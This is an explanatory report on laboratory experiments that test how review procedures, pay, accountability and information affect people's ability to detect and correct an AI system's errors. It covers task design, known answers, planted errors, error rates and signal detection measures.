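# Laboratory experiments on how review procedures, incentives and information affect people's detection of AI errors

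## What these experiments test and why they are run in a laboratory

Many organisations have an AI system produce a first answer, such as a diagnosis or a loan decision, and then ask a person to check it. A reviewer, or overseer, is anyone who checks an AI system's output and can accept, reject or correct it. Laboratory experiments on AI review measure how well reviewers check this output and whether the rules they work under make them better or worse at it. A researcher gives participants a set of AI answers, some wrong, varies a rule, and counts how many of the wrong ones they catch.

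Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, ran a task of this sort with 180 people hired through Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. The participant sees a distorted photograph, the AI's guess at what is in it, and a rating of the AI's confidence from very low to very high. She can accept the guess or solve the image herself, in which case the guess disappears and a grid of sixteen possible labels appears. Under the baseline pay rule, she earns 6 pence for every correct final answer either way. There are thirty images and a five-minute time limit. The researchers know the right label for every image because the dataset includes it, but the participant doesn't see these labels.

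The method depends on that hidden label, which is the known answer. It lets researchers count a missed error when a participant accepts a wrong guess, and damage from the review itself when she replaces a correct guess with a wrong label. They can then calculate the detection rate (the share of wrong AI answers that reviewers flag as wrong) and the false-alarm rate (the share of correct answers that reviewers flag as wrong). The correction rate is stricter than the detection rate, counting only the wrong answers that the reviewer replaces with the right one. Using signal detection theory, a set of measures from psychology, researchers can combine detections and false alarms to separate a reviewer's skill from her general tendency to flag answers as wrong.

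Reviewers can catch most of an AI's errors and still lower accuracy if they raise too many false alarms by rejecting correct answers. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical hospital where the AI diagnoses 90% of cases correctly and doctors working alone diagnose 80% correctly. If each case has only two possible diagnoses and the doctors' mistakes are independent of the AI's, doctor and AI will disagree in 26 of 100 cases, and the AI will be right in 18 of those. A doctor who overrode the AI at every disagreement would catch eight of its ten errors but also reject 18 correct diagnoses, lowering the hospital's accuracy from 90% to 80%.

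Overreliance is accepting AI output that one's own judgement would have improved on, and underreliance is rejecting output that was better than one's own judgement. People often blame overreliance on automation bias, a tendency to go along with the machine more or less automatically, but it can also occur without any bias. Holstein and colleagues point out that checking takes effort, so when a right answer pays little, a perfectly rational reviewer with full information will accept some AI answers that she could have improved on. Changing how that reviewer is paid might reduce her overreliance, but a course on cognitive bias would not.

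### Why workplace records rarely settle the question

An insurer can't tell from its logs alone what share of AI errors its reviewers catch, because an error that nobody noticed is recorded as an ordinary approval. Suppose last month's log contains 1,000 AI decisions and 40 overrides, all of them justified. The reviewers caught 80% of the AI's mistakes if it made 50, but only 10% if it made 400, and the log would be the same in either case. A rise in overrides is also hard to interpret, since the reviewers may have become better at spotting errors or the AI may have become worse. In practice, some of the overrides will be mistakes too.

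Organisations can solve part of this problem by paying for audits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which the reviewer agreed with the AI, to find rubber-stamping. Holstein and colleagues note that hospitals, legal reviewers and content moderators tend to log individual decisions, and that the outcomes often become observable over time. But auditors aren't given the correct answers either. In some work the outcome is known only after years, and a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.

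Even with complete records of every error, comparisons between departments could mislead, because organisations do not choose their review rules at random. A hospital tends to add a second reader where it has already had trouble, and managers give difficult files to their best people. Someone who compares departments with and without a second reader may well find more errors in the departments that have one, and wrongly conclude that the second reader causes them.

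An organisation also cannot judge whether human review works by how comfortable people feel about it. In-Mind describes strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI in medicine or the courts when a human is involved, but much weaker evidence that human involvement reduces the risks. Public confidence can therefore rise while the number of uncaught errors stays the same.

### What the experiments borrow from economics

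Experimental economists pay participants according to what they do, to address the common complaint that people in laboratory studies have no reason to care. Vernon Smith, who worked out the theory in the 1970s, called this induced value. The researcher attaches money to an outcome, so that someone with no interest in distorted photographs still wants to label them correctly. This works only if the participant wants more money and understands how her payment depends on her choices. The money also has to outweigh her other concerns during the task, such as boredom or the wish to be finished.

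In the photograph task, everyone received £1 for taking part, which gave no incentive to answer accurately because it did not depend on performance. The incentive came from the pence paid per correct answer. Participants could earn at most £1.80 this way, and they earned 81 pence on average across all the pay rules in the study. They had five minutes for thirty images, or ten seconds an image, so spending longer on one photograph left less time for the others. Holstein and colleagues wanted this trade-off because real reviewers with full caseloads face it too.

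A few pence may not outweigh a participant's wish to be finished. In Holstein and colleagues' model, people are less tempted to accept whatever the AI proposes as the stakes grow, so an experiment with tiny payments may exaggerate how readily people accept answers without checking them. The choice of payment matters enough that *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) is entirely about how to design incentives in human-AI decision studies.

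Random assignment solves the problem raised by the hospital with the second reader. Holstein and colleagues randomly divided their participants into three groups of sixty and gave each group a different pay rule, called its treatment. Each group then has roughly the same mix of careful and careless people, so if one group catches more errors, by a margin too large to be luck, the pay rule is the likely cause. This holds for the people in the study, but radiologists or loan officers may not respond as students and online workers do.

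A comparison between groups is easiest to interpret when they differ in only one way, as they nearly do in *Confirmation bias* (2025). *Confirmation bias* had people judge whether an AI assistant's answers were right. All participants heard that a second AI would later try to imitate their way of checking, and that they would join a pool of "super-contributors" for future studies if the imitation raised accuracy by ten percentage points or more. One group also heard that success would bring a £6 bonus, while the other heard only that the researchers would let them know. Any difference in how the two groups worked can then be attributed to knowing about the money.

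One of Holstein and colleagues' treatments added a bonus of 3 pence for solving an image independently and correctly, but cut the ordinary reward from 6 pence to 3 to keep the maximum payout at £1.80. Comparing this treatment with the baseline therefore shows the effect of changing both payments, not of the bonus alone. An employer with a fixed budget probably wants this comparison, because the two pay packages have the same maximum.

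Economists also have a norm against lying to participants, which psychologists observe less strictly. A participant who suspects that the bonus will never come, or that the AI is a fake, responds to that suspicion, and the researcher no longer knows what rule the experiment tested. The £6 offer, for example, depended on a test that the researchers planned to run a month or two later, so it could motivate only participants who trusted them to run it and pay. Under this norm, researchers can still withhold details, such as where the AI's mistakes are when they tell participants that it makes some. Participants also have to understand the rule as well as believe it, so Holstein and colleagues tested them on it before the task and excluded anyone who failed twice.

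### Four kinds of rule

Holstein and colleagues varied pay. An organisation can also change the review procedure, the reviewers' accountability and the information they get. Most of the advice that organisations receive on human oversight concerns one of these four institutional designs.

Reviewers' incentives include their career prospects as well as their wages. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding the AI not harm a reviewer's career. Such harm is a real concern where managers judge people by the number of cases they close. A reviewer on a flat salary whose promotion depends on speed still has an incentive to accept the AI's output.

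Procedure is about who looks, when, and in what order. One common proposal is to make the reviewer commit to her own judgement before the AI's recommendation appears. The EU's AI Act contains another. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the Commission's online edition of the Act's provision on human oversight, nobody may act on a match from a high-risk remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. (There are exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where the law considers this disproportionate.)

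An accountability rule requires reviewers to answer to someone for their decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends asking reviewers to document their reasons both when they agree with the AI and when they disagree. If an organisation asks for reasons only when they disagree, agreeing takes less effort. Finally, information is what reviewers know about the AI when they decide, including how confident it is, what drove its output and what its limits are.

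These categories overlap. Writing down a reason, for example, both adds a step to the procedure and makes reviewers accountable. If it helps, the experimenter still has to work out whether reviewers did better because they had to justify their decisions or only because they slowed down.

All four leave the AI model unchanged, so two groups could receive exactly the same AI answers and differ only in the conditions under which they review them. Retraining the model would not allow this comparison, because it changes which answers are wrong and perhaps how hard the wrong ones are to spot. Reviewers might then miss fewer errors simply because there were fewer to miss.

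Rules about what information reviewers see are close to the border between changing the review and changing the AI. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) sort the influences on oversight into human, technical and organisational factors, and they count explanations and statements of uncertainty as technical, along with the model's reliability. That makes sense for someone building a system. For an experiment on review, it is more useful to ask whether the AI's answer has changed. Showing the confidence score to one group and hiding it from the other leaves the answer the same, so it is a change to the review.

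### Who is asking for this evidence

AI safety research is one source of demand for these experiments. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, leads the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million (according to the project's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*) for work on keeping AI systems under control and true to human intentions. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* lists "systematic human error" among the problems on the project's research agenda. Developers train AI models partly on the judgements of human raters, who have limited attention and predictable biases. If raters regularly miss an error, the model is trained as if work containing it were good.

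AISI treats this as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people with their own interests and limitations still produce a good collective result. It asks similar questions to those above, such as whether developers should give more weight to more confident raters, and whether raters do better if they discuss a case first or have more time. AISI also assumes that each output has a true quality that someone could in theory know, even if the rater cannot see it at once. Without that assumption, there would be no known answer to score raters against. The one difference from the ordinary office case is that AISI assumes the model has more information about the task than the people judging it. In its agenda, AISI separately asks for trials of procedures for human auditors who investigate suspicious behaviour by AI systems, to make these audits both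 cheap and effective.

The other source of demand is the EU's AI Act. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output.

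These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were running late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the new dates are fixed, so a missing standard alone will not delay them again. Systems already on the market by those dates must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

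Article 14 does not require anyone to test whether the oversight works. While the Act was still a proposal, a researcher writing in The Parliament Magazine called for randomised controlled trials of human oversight as part of the conformity assessment required for high-risk systems. In the researcher's own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. An article in In-Mind describes the Act's approach to oversight as "at best, empirically naïve". Gaube and colleagues are more sympathetic to oversight as a safeguard, but still write that the conditions under which it works "are yet to be understood".

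*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) identifies a problem in the current law that would also affect a trial inside the conformity assessment. The provider must make overseers aware of automation bias, but the bias also has motivational and organisational causes, which the deployer controls. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or bank, and it must assign competent people to oversee the system. A provider could run an excellent trial with well-paid, unhurried reviewers and then sell the system to a customer who pays reviewers by the case and puts them under time pressure.

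## Building a review task with known answers and known errors

An experimenter who wants to measure how well people check an AI's work has to build the material they will check. She chooses a task, finds the right answer to every item, and decides where the AI's mistakes will come from and how common they will be. She also sets a time limit and writes the instructions. Any of these choices can change the number of errors reviewers catch, even if the review rule under study has no effect.

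### Three kinds of task

Distorted photographs, like those in Holstein and colleagues' experiment, are about the simplest material available. ImageNet-16H is a public collection of photographs from sixteen everyday categories, such as dogs and boats, to which researchers added visual noise. Reviewers need only ordinary eyesight. The noise makes the photographs hard to judge, but the right answer is still very secure because the label belongs to the undistorted original. The drawback is that an unsure reviewer can do little except look harder, whereas a loan officer with a doubtful file would have documents to read and people to phone.

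Fact-checking leaves more room for effort because reviewers need to read carefully and be willing to search. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people on Prolific judged whether statements were true. The screen showed the statement, the AI's estimate of the probability that it was true, a link to a Google search, and a slider for the participant's own estimate. The statements came from FEVEROUS, a database of about 80,000 claims that annotators wrote from passages and tables in Wikipedia. A separate set of annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or impossible to settle from the evidence. In the first stage of the experiment, 1,501 people judged thirty statements each and reported using an outside source for 64% of them.

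If participants can look up the answers in a task, they can also give the task to another AI. They have much less time to do this when they get only ten seconds with a noisy photograph. Agarwal and colleagues cite surveys in which fewer than 10% of Prolific users said they often used AI on the site. Their own participants also spent more time on a statement when the AI was unsure of it, which suggests they weren't pasting every statement into a chatbot. But the experiment ran in mid-2024, and designers today should probably assume more AI use.

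Grading and document review are the review tasks closest to what professional overseers do, and the hardest to score. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave twelve people with grading experience exam answers in programming or psychology that an AI had already marked. Reviewers need to know the subject, so the experimenter can't recruit just anyone.

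The right mark can also be a matter of opinion. One programming question concerned a function that keeps subtracting 2 from a starting number until it reaches exactly 5. The model answer is that the function stops if the starting number is odd and at least 5, and otherwise runs forever. Faas and colleagues used a language model to generate the "student" answers to the programming questions. According to one, the function stops for every number from 5 upwards and runs forever below 5. There was one point for saying when the function stops and one for saying when it doesn't, and the AI grader gave this answer zero. A strict marker would agree, since both halves get the even numbers wrong. A lenient marker might give a point for seeing that the function never stops below 5. If an overseer changes the zero to a one, the experimenter doesn't know whether to record a corrected error or a false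 alarm.

Faas and colleagues could accept this because they were studying how people approach the job and did not score detections. An experimenter who wants to score detections could have several experts mark every answer independently and keep only the answers on which they agree. This makes the known answers more reliable but removes the borderline cases, where human judgement may matter most.

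### Checking the known answers

Even a curated database needs cleaning. Agarwal and colleagues removed claims that the annotators could not settle, that had spelling or grammatical mistakes, or whose truth changes over time, such as a living person's age. That left 41,969 statements, 65.4% of them true. They then checked fifty themselves, disagreeing with the database's label on three and finding too little information to decide on three more. The three disagreements are 6% of the sample, but the sample is so small that the real share of wrong labels could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

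A few wrong labels distort the results more as the AI gets better. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 true-or-false labels are wrong, and that the AI is right 90% of the time whether the label is correct or wrong. Scored against the labels, the AI seems to make 148 mistakes, but only 94 are real. In the other 54 cases, the AI is right and the label is wrong. A flawless reviewer would flag only the 94, so her measured detection rate would be 64%. She would also flag six real mistakes that match wrong labels, which the experimenter would count as false alarms.

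It therefore makes sense to recheck by hand at least the items on which the AI and the label disagree. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes how the chemist Sebastian Pios did this when an AI model kept contradicting the boiling points in a widely used reference database. He assumed that the AI was wrong, went back to the original literature, and found that the errors were in the database. This check can't find mistakes that the AI and the label share, so it also makes sense to recheck a random sample of the items on which they agree.

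### Natural mistakes and planted ones

Agarwal and colleagues used the mistakes that an AI made by itself. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was among the best of mid-2024, whether each statement was true or false, and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. Natural mistakes like these are the ones that overseers would really meet, with whatever makes them plausible left in. (Because the AI gives a probability, the experimenter has to decide what counts as a mistake. If she counts everything on the wrong side of 50%, a false statement rated 51% likely to be true is as much an error as one rated 99%.)

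However, there may be too few natural mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that if they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best division of work between people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. An experimenter can use a current model and search a huge pool for its few errors, or use an old model and study errors that overseers no longer encounter. Natural errors in documents also take a lot of work to confirm. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduced SPOT, a dataset of 91 errors in 83 published papers. Each error was serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction and was checked with the paper's authors.

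Reviewers may also be unable to correct an AI's natural mistakes. An AI tends to fail on the noisiest photographs, and people can't make those out either. If nobody could have corrected the errors, even the best pay rule will look useless. Agarwal and colleagues' set-up partly avoids this problem, since participants could search the web and GPT-4o could not. The AI's estimates were also only weakly correlated with those of unaided participants after controlling for whether the statement was true, so people had something to add.

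An experimenter who plants errors can choose their number, type and location. The best-known example comes from medicine and predates modern AI. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports on 607 people who reviewed papers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes the papers as three previously published reports of randomised trials with the authors' names removed. The researchers added nine major and five minor errors of method to each one. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

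In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) tested training by randomly assigning reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught package or no training. Both trained groups found more major errors soon afterwards, but ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes openness in peer review, notes that the advantage had gone six months later and that trained reviewers were more likely to recommend rejection. All three papers contained planted errors, so without an error-free paper for comparison, it is hard to tell whether training made reviewers better at finding errors or just more inclined to criticise.

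In the 2026 preprint *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*, which has not yet been peer reviewed, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave the same three papers to fifteen large language models. According to Geekweek, a Polish technology site, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the planted errors and the weakest found more than half, compared with 27% for the human reviewers. The averages in the 2008 paper come to between 29% and 33% of the major errors, so the 27% probably rests on a different count, perhaps one that includes the minor errors. The models might have seen the old papers during training, so the team also planted errors in 58 trials published in 2026, where detection reached 99%.

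Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones because they can clash with the correct text around them. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, no model tested found more than about 21% of SPOT's natural errors, which lends this some support. But those were 2025 models tested on a different set of papers, so planting may not explain the whole gap in detection rates.

Planted errors can also be very hard to spot. Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes an unreviewed 2026 preprint in which researchers gave 225 physicians written neurocritical care cases with AI advice. When the researchers had steered the advice towards a harmful choice, physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time, against 2.0% with sound advice. Only two of the 225 noticed the manipulation. Language models have also made errors easier to plant. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025)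 used them to insert errors into peer-reviewed papers.

An experimenter who plants an error knows that the planted sentence is wrong, but she still doesn't know that the rest of the document is right. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used a language model to count mistakes in published AI papers, and Qazinform reports that objective errors in papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose from an average of 3.8 per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. In the 2026 extension of the *BMJ* trial, the models reported flaws in 14% to 29% of cases where nobody had planted any. Geekweek treats these as false alarms, but also says that the models found real weaknesses in unaltered papers from leading medical journals, most often conclusions that went beyond the results. Some of the false alarms may therefore be correct detections. A researcher using planted errors should have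 experts check every objection to supposedly clean text before counting it against the reviewer.

A mixture of natural and planted errors seems best for most experiments on review rules. The experimenter can use the model's own mistakes where it makes enough that people can fix, and plant errors modelled on real failures where it doesn't. Recording which errors are natural and which are planted lets the experimenter check whether a rule works on both.

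### How often the AI should be wrong

If the AI is wrong 5% of the time and each participant checks forty answers, each will see two errors on average. A participant who sees two errors can only have a detection rate of 0%, 50% or 100%. An obvious solution is to oversample errors by choosing items so that the AI is wrong much more often than it would be in use.

Oversampling errors changes how a sensible reviewer behaves. Suppose a reviewer suspects 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, she will suspect 125 of 1,000 answers, and only 30 of those will be wrong. If a mistaken objection is as bad as a missed error, she should accept all 125. If the AI is wrong half the time, she will suspect 350 answers, and 300 of those will be wrong, so she should object to all 350. Her detection rate rises from 0% to 60% and her false-alarm rate from 0% to 10%, but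 she is no better at telling wrong answers from right ones.

Reviewers need some idea of the AI's error rate to adjust to it, but participants form one quickly. Agarwal and colleagues showed participants the true answer after every statement. Even without feedback, anyone who notices several obvious AI errors will start to distrust the AI. An experiment with a 50% error rate therefore provides little evidence of how many errors the same people would catch at 5%. It may still show which of two review rules is better, but only if the ranking doesn't depend on the error rate, which researchers can't assume in advance.

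The clean alternative is to keep the AI's natural error rate and collect more data. Agarwal and colleagues drew statements at random from their whole database. Anyone who always followed GPT-4o would have been right 73.3% of the time, so each participant saw about eight AI mistakes in thirty statements, and participants in the first stage saw around 12,000 in total. A more accurate AI would make this approach much more expensive.

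### Describing the AI without deceiving anyone

Oversampling the AI's errors also makes it easy to mislead participants by accident. The statement "This AI is 95% accurate" may be true of the AI in general but far from true of the forty answers in the task. Participants who believe it will accept too many wrong answers, and those who realize it is false will wonder what else they have been told is untrue.

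The same problem affects confidence scores. Agarwal and colleagues calibrated their AI so that about 90% of the statements it rated 90% likely to be true were true. They sorted GPT-4o's raw scores into 200 bins and replaced each score with the share of true statements in its bin. Suppose an experimenter has 100 statements rated at 90%, of which 90 are true, and wants a higher share of AI errors. She keeps all ten false statements and only thirty of the true ones. The screen still shows 90%, but only 75% of the remaining statements are true. She has to recalculate the scores for the set that participants will see.

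Agarwal and colleagues told participants what share of the statements in the database was true and that the AI's estimates were calibrated, then asked questions to check that they understood. This works because both facts applied to the items participants saw. An experimenter who oversamples errors can be equally honest by saying that she draws each answer from a pool in which the AI is wrong 30% of the time. Announcing that exactly twelve of the forty answers are wrong would be worse, because a participant could stop looking after finding the twelfth.

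The experimenter can also tell participants nothing about the AI's accuracy, which economists' norm against lying allows. But participants then guess the accuracy based on the chatbots they use at home, and their guesses differ.

Researchers also need to be careful how they describe planted errors to participants. "An AI wrote these answers" is false if the researcher rewrote a quarter of them. If she asked a language model to write wrong answers, the statement is true but misleading, because participants will assume that the AI was meant to answer correctly. "Some of these answers contain mistakes that we selected or added" is honest and doesn't reveal where the mistakes are, but it does put people on their guard. The *BMJ* reviewers didn't know that anyone had put errors into their papers, so their scores reflect ordinary vigilance. Telling participants to expect mistakes measures something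 closer to the best that people can do. Someone overseeing an AI at work is usually between the two, because she knows that the AI makes mistakes but has no particular reason to suspect the answer in front of her.

### Time limits and instructions

A time limit determines whether reviewers can check everything or have to choose what to check. In the fact-checking experiment, participants spent an average of 47 seconds on each statement, and the median participant took 44 minutes to finish the whole session. Faas and colleagues gave graders twenty minutes to check two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds an answer. This was deliberately too little time to mark every answer properly. Participants read that the AI had already done the grading, that checking should be faster than marking by hand, and that the professor had allowed only twenty minutes. They also read that the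 goal was not to do the job as well as possible, and that they should use the time to think about how they would approach it.

Most participants in all four workshops nevertheless began by grading every test themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient and often frustrating, and on reflection agreed that there wasn't enough time for it. One psychologist knew she was meant to be overseeing the AI but said the layout of the answers had made her fall back on her old habits of marking exams. Participants in an experiment on review may therefore just redo the original task with the AI's answer beside them, without the experimenter realizing it, though twelve people are too few to establish how common this is.

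Their other strategies would distort a detection rate in different ways. Some concentrated on answers with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worst, and others on whatever was easiest to check. One looked for students whom the AI had marked too harshly, reasoning that a few extra points do a student no harm. A reviewer like this might catch nearly all the undeserved fails but hardly any of the undeserved passes, so an experimenter who cares about both has to say so in the instructions.

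Reviewers also take instructions from the layout. When the graders designed their own interfaces, two of the four groups left out the accept-or-reject button for each test and kept only a button to finish the job, hoping to discourage regrading. An experimenter who copies this design can't tell from the flags alone whether a reviewer approved an unflagged answer or never read it. Recording which answers the reviewer opened, and for how long, would at least help separate the two cases.

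The *BMJ* trial shows how much a score can depend on what people think their job is. Reviewers advise an editor on whether to publish a paper, so a reviewer who finds biased randomisation can recommend rejection and stop there, since eight further errors would not change the advice. According to Geekweek, nobody had told the reviewers to list every mistake, and Rust's team accepts that many may have stopped at the first fatal flaw. Nihar Shah, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who worked on *FLAWS*, calls the comparison between reviewers and language models somewhat unfair because a model doesn't stop looking. The models also benefited from reporting standards that were not yet in common use in 2008.

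The objection is a good one, but early stopping can't explain all the missed errors. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection had presumably found no fatal flaw, so they had no reason to stop early. If early stopping were the only cause, they should have found at least as many errors as those who recommended rejection, but Schroter and colleagues report that they found fewer. Fewer than 40% of them identified biased randomisation, the error that reviewers caught most often, compared with more than 60% of those who recommended rejection.

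Nobody can now work out how many errors went unreported because reviewers stopped early and how many because reviewers missed them. A new experiment could separate the two by asking half the reviewers to decide whether the paper should be published and the other half to list every error they can find. An experimenter studying AI review faces the same choice on a smaller scale. She can ask reviewers to decide whether a report is good enough to send or to mark every mistake in it, but only the second task gives a detection rate that she can take at face value.

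### What to check in a pilot

A pilot with a few dozen people costs little compared with a full experiment on material that can't show an effect. It should answer at least these questions.

1. Can unaided people do the task at all? Show the items without the AI's answers and compare the results with guessing, which gives 1 in 16 for the photographs and 1 in 2 for true-or-false statements. In the fact-checking experiment, people were right 62% of the time when the AI's estimate was an uninformative 50%, so they clearly knew or found something.

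2. Can they fix the particular items that the AI gets wrong? A good overall score can hide a set of AI errors that nobody can correct. Drop those items, or keep a few and analyse them separately.

3. Is anyone at the floor or the ceiling? A reviewer who finds nothing can't get worse, and one who finds everything can't improve. *Keep calm and carry on* gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the first *BMJ* paper, where the average was 2.58 errors out of nine, so a fair number of reviewers probably found one or none. In an earlier study, from 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn planted eight errors in a paper and no reviewer found more than five, as *The Peer Review Process* recounts. At 96% to 99%, the best language models have the opposite problem, and the same papers could barely register a better one.

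4. Does the answer depend on the kind of error? *Student Ability to Identify Errors in Texts* describes a one-semester writing course after which students were better at spotting surface mistakes but no better at spotting problems with the text as a whole. An experiment that planted only typos would have declared the course a success.

5. What did participants think they were doing? Ask them afterwards how they went about it, whether they redid the work or stopped early, how often they thought the AI was wrong, and whether they believed what the instructions said about it.

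## Measuring detection and correction with enough data

Because the experimenter knows the correct answers, she can sort each reviewer's decisions into four cells, depending on whether the AI was right or wrong and whether the reviewer accepted its answer or objected. Suppose a control group and a treated group each review 200 AI outputs, 20 of them wrong.

| | AI output wrong (20) | AI output right (180) |
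|---|---|---|
| Reviewer objects | Detection: 12 control, 15 treated | False alarm: 18 control, 38 treated |
| Reviewer accepts | Missed error: 8 control, 5 treated | Correct acceptance: 162 control, 142 treated |

The detection rate is 60% in the control group and 75% in the treated group, while the false-alarm rate is 10% in the control group and 21% in the treated group. A specialist who has to check every flagged case will also care what share of the flags are justified. That share is 12 in 30 (40%) in the control group and 15 in 53 (28%) in the treated group.

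Psychologists have older names for these cells. In *Beyond detection rate*, which includes a primer on signal detection theory, a detection is a "hit" and the bottom-right cell is a "correct rejection". That second name is confusing in AI review, because a reviewer who makes a correct rejection has accepted the AI's answer. (What she has rejected is the idea that it contains an error.)

Trust questionnaires can't replace these counts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI at the right times, and cites evidence that trust ratings are a poor measure of this. It excludes studies that measured only how often people agreed with the AI, because whether a high agreement rate is good depends on how often the AI was right.

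### Detecting an error and correcting it

Gaube and colleagues distinguish between monitoring an AI system and intervening in it. Monitoring means noticing the signs of a problem and interpreting them correctly. Intervening also takes the skill and authority to act on it. For example, a radiologist may see that the AI's diagnosis is wrong but not know the right one, so she detects the error but doesn't correct it.

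How much this matters depends on the task. Anyone who objects to a wrong answer about a true-or-false statement has also given the right one. But a reviewer who correctly rejects "dog" for one of Holstein and colleagues' photographs still has fifteen other labels to choose from. She may also reject a correct guess and then pick the same label herself, in which case the false alarm only wastes time.

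Final accuracy, the share of answers that are right after review, can therefore differ a lot between groups with the same detection and false-alarm rates. In a true-or-false task, the control reviewers would fix 12 errors and leave 162 correct outputs alone, so 174 of the 200 final answers (87%) would be right. That is worse than the 90% the AI achieves alone. The treated reviewers would finish at 78.5%.

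Now suppose there are many possible answers. The control reviewers find the right one for nine of the 12 errors they detect, so their correction rate is 9 in 20, or 45%. They return to the AI's answer in 12 of their 18 false alarms, so they spoil only six correct outputs. They finish with 183 right answers (91.5%), three more than the AI had before review.

### Comparing reviewers with the AI alone and the person alone

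Suppose people are right 70% of the time on their own and 87% of the time with help from an AI that is right 90% of the time. An organisation would still do better to use the AI alone, but an experiment that compared only assisted and unaided people would not show this. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the better of the AI alone and the person alone as the baseline that a combination has to beat.

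People who get AI advice are often more accurate than people who don't, but not than the AI itself. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 77% of the time. In 21% of cases the AI was right and the person's own answer was wrong, and people switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of those cases. In another 13% the AI was wrong and the person was right, and people kept their own answer in 80% of those cases. These averages imply that people would be right about 69% of the time alone and, if nobody abandons an answer that the AI agrees with, 73% or 74% of the time with advice.

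The choice of baseline also affects whether reviewers seem to rely on the AI too much or too little. In 1,000 cases at In-Mind's hypothetical hospital, the doctor and the AI disagree 260 times. The AI is right in 180 of those cases and the doctor in 80. Both are wrong in another 20 cases. Suppose the doctor follows the AI in 80% of the disagreements, chosen roughly at random. She accepts the AI's wrong diagnosis in 64 cases she would have got right, and overrides its correct diagnosis in 36. Most of her mistakes come from accepting the AI's answer, which looks like overreliance. But her accuracy is 88%, and always accepting the AI's answer would have given her 90%.

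Guo and colleagues address this puzzle by comparing the reviewer with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. If nothing about a case indicates who is right, the ideal decision-maker follows the AI in every disagreement, so the doctor relies on it too little. At the other extreme, if every case contains clues that show who is right, the ideal decision-maker overrides the AI in exactly the 80 cases where the doctor is right and reaches 98% accuracy. By this standard, the doctor relies on the AI slightly too much, since she overrides it only 52 times.

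With 52 perfectly chosen overrides, she would have reached 95.2%. So of the ten points between her 88% and the ideal 98%, she lost 2.8 by overriding too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and 7.2 by overriding in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. A rule that only encouraged her to override more often would leave most of the loss in place.

### Separating skill from suspicion

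The treated reviewers in the first example caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. They may have become better at recognising errors, or just more suspicious. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to distinguish the two. In this theory, every output gives the reviewer some evidence that it is wrong, such as a figure that seems too high. Wrong outputs usually give more evidence than correct ones, but the amounts overlap. The reviewer objects when the evidence passes her threshold.

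Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the average evidence from wrong outputs and the average from correct ones. The criterion, written c, is how far her threshold lies above the midpoint between those two averages. If the evidence is normally distributed, with the same spread for wrong and correct outputs, the experimenter can calculate both from the detection rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

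d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z is the inverse normal function, which turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who objects at random has a d' of 0. A positive c means that a person needs fairly strong evidence before objecting, and a negative c means that the person objects readily. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains how to calculate these measures for several kinds of task.

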